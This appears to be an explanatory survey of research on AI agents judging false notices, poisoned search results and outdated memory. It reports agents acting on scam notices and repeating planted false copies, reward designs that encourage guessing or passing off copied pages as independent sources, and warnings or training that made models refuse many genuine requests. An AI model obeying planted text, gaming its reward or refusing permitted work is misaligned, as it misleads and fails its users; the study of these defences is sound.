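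The researchers trained two small models to refuse to act on 249 false notices and to follow 249 genuine ones. They also trained a control version of each model on genuine notices only. The test used 204 real scam messages and false claims, and 203 genuine requests. The models rated each notice before acting.

| Model | Training | Acted on a real attack | Carried out a genuine request |
|---|---|---|---|
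| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 77.5% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| | False and genuine notices | 27.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 86.8% | 97.5% |
| | Genuine notices only | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| | False and genuine notices | 15.5% | 83.9% |

Training on genuine notices alone made both models more gullible. Many developers train agents on examples of successful tasks, and if the documents in those examples are always trustworthy, the training does not teach agents to be cautious.

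The mixed training improved discernment as well as caution. Based on the figures in the table, d′ rose from about 1.2 to 2.4 in Llama and from 0.8 to 2.0 in Gemma. But the training also led Gemma to fail to carry out about one genuine request in six.

The protection was weaker when the researchers did not ask for a credibility rating, which an agent in ordinary use would rarely have to give. Llama then acted on 70.9% of attacks, and its improvement over the control version varied so much between training runs that it could be chance. Gemma acted on 43.8% of attacks but also carried out 99.0% of genuine requests, so asking it for a rating had made it more reluctant to act on anything.

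Unlike the training notices, the attacks came from real archives, so this is a reasonable test of how the models handle unfamiliar wording, but the tools were the same in training and testing. Because the notices contained requests for action, the models may also have learned to recognise risky requests, which is a different skill from judging whether a plain statement is true.

### Searching past the copies

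A search agent may need to find good evidence before it can weigh that evidence. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) gave agents questions that they could answer from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, then added up to eight paraphrased copies of a false answer. The page with the true answer remained available. Agents could make four searches and saw three passages each time.

Eight false copies overturned most of the answers that agents had got right. The copies filled the top search results, and agents stopped searching as soon as they read a passage that stated an answer. Agents that found the original page followed the false copies 25% to 34% of the time, compared with 70% to 85% for those that didn't. Some of this difference may arise because the original page is easier to find for easier questions, but the difference suggests that the agents' main weakness was stopping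 too early.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made this worse. It rewards an agent for a right answer and gives it nothing for either a wrong answer or declining to answer, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. Training also usually uses clean collections, where repeated claims are rarely false.

Yang and colleagues therefore changed the collection in five ways and rewarded a different response where necessary:

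| Change to the collection | Response to reward |
|---|---|
| Add copies of the original page | The original answer |
| Add copies of a false claim | The original answer |
| Add copies of a true claim in the same words | The original answer |
| Edit the original page to give a new answer | The new answer |
| Remove the evidence for the answer | Decline to answer |

The true and false claims differed only in the answer they gave, so the agent couldn't use the wording or the number of copies to decide which to believe. The edited page protects against the opposite mistake of relying on memory, because an agent that did so would give the wrong answer.

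The researchers first trained the agent on demonstrations from a larger model, which had a list of the articles that led to the answer. They kept only the successful searches and removed the list before showing them to the agent. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent earned 1 point for a right answer after finding the original page, 0.25 for a right answer without finding it, 0 for declining a question it could have answered, and −0.1 for a wrong answer, plus a bonus for finding the relevant pages.

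The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

| Version | Followed one false copy | Followed eight false copies | Found the original page despite eight copies | Declined when the evidence was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 37.6% |
| No extra training, with a filter | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% | 48.0% |
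| EchoSpec with the filter | 13.8% | 12.8% | 29.4% | 36.5% |

The first two columns count only questions that the agent had answered correctly before the researchers added the copies. The filter, TrustRAG, groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups. It worked better than the training against eight copies, but it helped much less against a single copy, which has no near-duplicates for the filter to group. The two methods worked best together.

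The trained agent was also less easily misled when using two search engines it had not trained with. But when there were eight copies, it still missed the original page about three-quarters of the time and answered only 16.7% of all questions correctly, up from 5.5%. More of the benefit came from no longer repeating the false claim than from finding the truth.

The agent was not very good at knowing when to decline, either. It declined 37.6% of questions when the evidence was missing and 27.8% when it was there. The small penalty for wrong answers may be part of the reason. If p is the probability that an answer is right and λ is the penalty for a wrong one, an agent that has found the original page does better by answering whenever

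p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a λ of 0.1, the threshold is 9%, so an agent that maximized this reward would give an answer even if it thought the answer was 90% likely to be wrong.

### When the agent's memory is out of date

Even a simple warning can make an agent reject true information. When Kanaan and colleagues warned Gemini 3.6 Flash about false notices, the share it acted on fell from 29% to 7%, but the share of genuine requests it carried out also fell, from 89% to 48%. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished false notices from genuine requests, dropped from about 1.8 to 1.4.

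An agent can also place too much trust in its own memory. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a program that writes a new document for each query. The program separately controls whether the document looks trustworthy, is relevant and is factually correct. In tests of 12 systems, agents answered many older Wikipedia questions correctly from memory even when every document was wrong. These answers don't necessarily show good judgement, because an agent with the same habit would reject a correct page about something that had changed since its training.

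Several of the agents also answered confidently from documents with obvious warning signs, such as a web address from a list of fake news sites. But the researchers changed only one property at a time, so the documents that looked unreliable were still accurate, and agents that believed them were right. To measure discernment, a test would also need documents that look unreliable and are wrong.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied how reinforcement learning changes the balance between old knowledge and new evidence. They trained very small models on millions of simple puzzle games, in which a key opens a chest four times in five. In a few games the lock has changed, the key never works, and the player needs a hammer. If the lock changes with probability ν, the chance that it has changed after k failures of the key is

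ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

With ν at 5%, one failure raises this chance to 21% and two raise it to 57%. Given the rewards in the game, a player should switch to the hammer once the chance passes about 44%, so it should try the key twice.

Before reinforcement learning, the models chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, they chose it 10% of the time after one failure and 77% after two. Reinforcement learning made them less likely to switch when the evidence was weak and more likely to switch when it was strong.

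This worked only if the models already switched fairly often. When the switch appeared in no more than 1 of 232 relevant decisions in the original games, none of 90 training runs learned it, because a model can't be rewarded for a switch it never makes. Reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer. At 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs did learn it when given four or eight times as much training.

An experiment with a broken lock and models of a few million parameters is very different from an agent reading the news. Still, the result is consistent with EchoSpec, where agents trained by reinforcement learning without the demonstrations still followed eight false copies 69.4% of the time. If a model almost never accepts a surprising but true page, rewarding right answers may not be enough to teach it to do so. A developer might first need to show it examples of agents that checked such a page and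 changed their minds.

### Rewarding careful use of sources

An agent can answer correctly without using its sources well. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a correctness check. A third cited several pages that traced back to the same original source.

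The researchers trained a small model to grade how an answer uses its evidence. The model checks whether the main claim has a citation, whether more than one source supports it, and whether those sources are independent. It then checks whether the answer describes any disagreement between sources, attributes each view to its source, and considers authority and date when choosing between them. The grade, from 1 to 7, depends on how many of these checks the answer passes before it fails one. Authority still counts, but only once the answer has passed the checks on independence and disagreement.

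The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to write answers from a fixed set of documents, with these grades as the only reward. The average grade, as assigned by a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. This doesn't show that the answers became more accurate, because the grades measure how an answer handles evidence, not whether it is true. The reward also creates an incentive to present copies as independent sources, because an honest answer can't score above 3 if every supporting page has the same origin.

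Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MetaResearcher*, propose training agents in a simulated web that changes over time and includes retracted papers, corrected news stories and false articles that imitate respected journals. They have published the design and a plan for testing it, but no results.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* asks models to ignore instructions in retrieved text and to rely on reliable sources. The first is much easier to train, because a developer can plant a command in a page and check whether the agent carried it out, without knowing whether anything else on the page is true. Training an agent to believe the right pages requires the developer to know whether each page is true.

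Marchal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose the broader aim that agents should demonstrate competence, make falsifiable claims, and behave in what they call epistemically virtuous ways. They also want technical systems that record where information came from. These records could supply some of the evidence needed for training, for example by showing that two pages copied the same report.

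General aims of this kind don't specify how sure an agent should be before it repeats a claim, but anyone who trains an agent with rewards has to choose a number. Under EchoSpec's formula, the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, and more than 90% sure if the penalty is 9. A museum visitor might prefer the lower threshold, while a patient asking about a drug dose would probably want the higher one.
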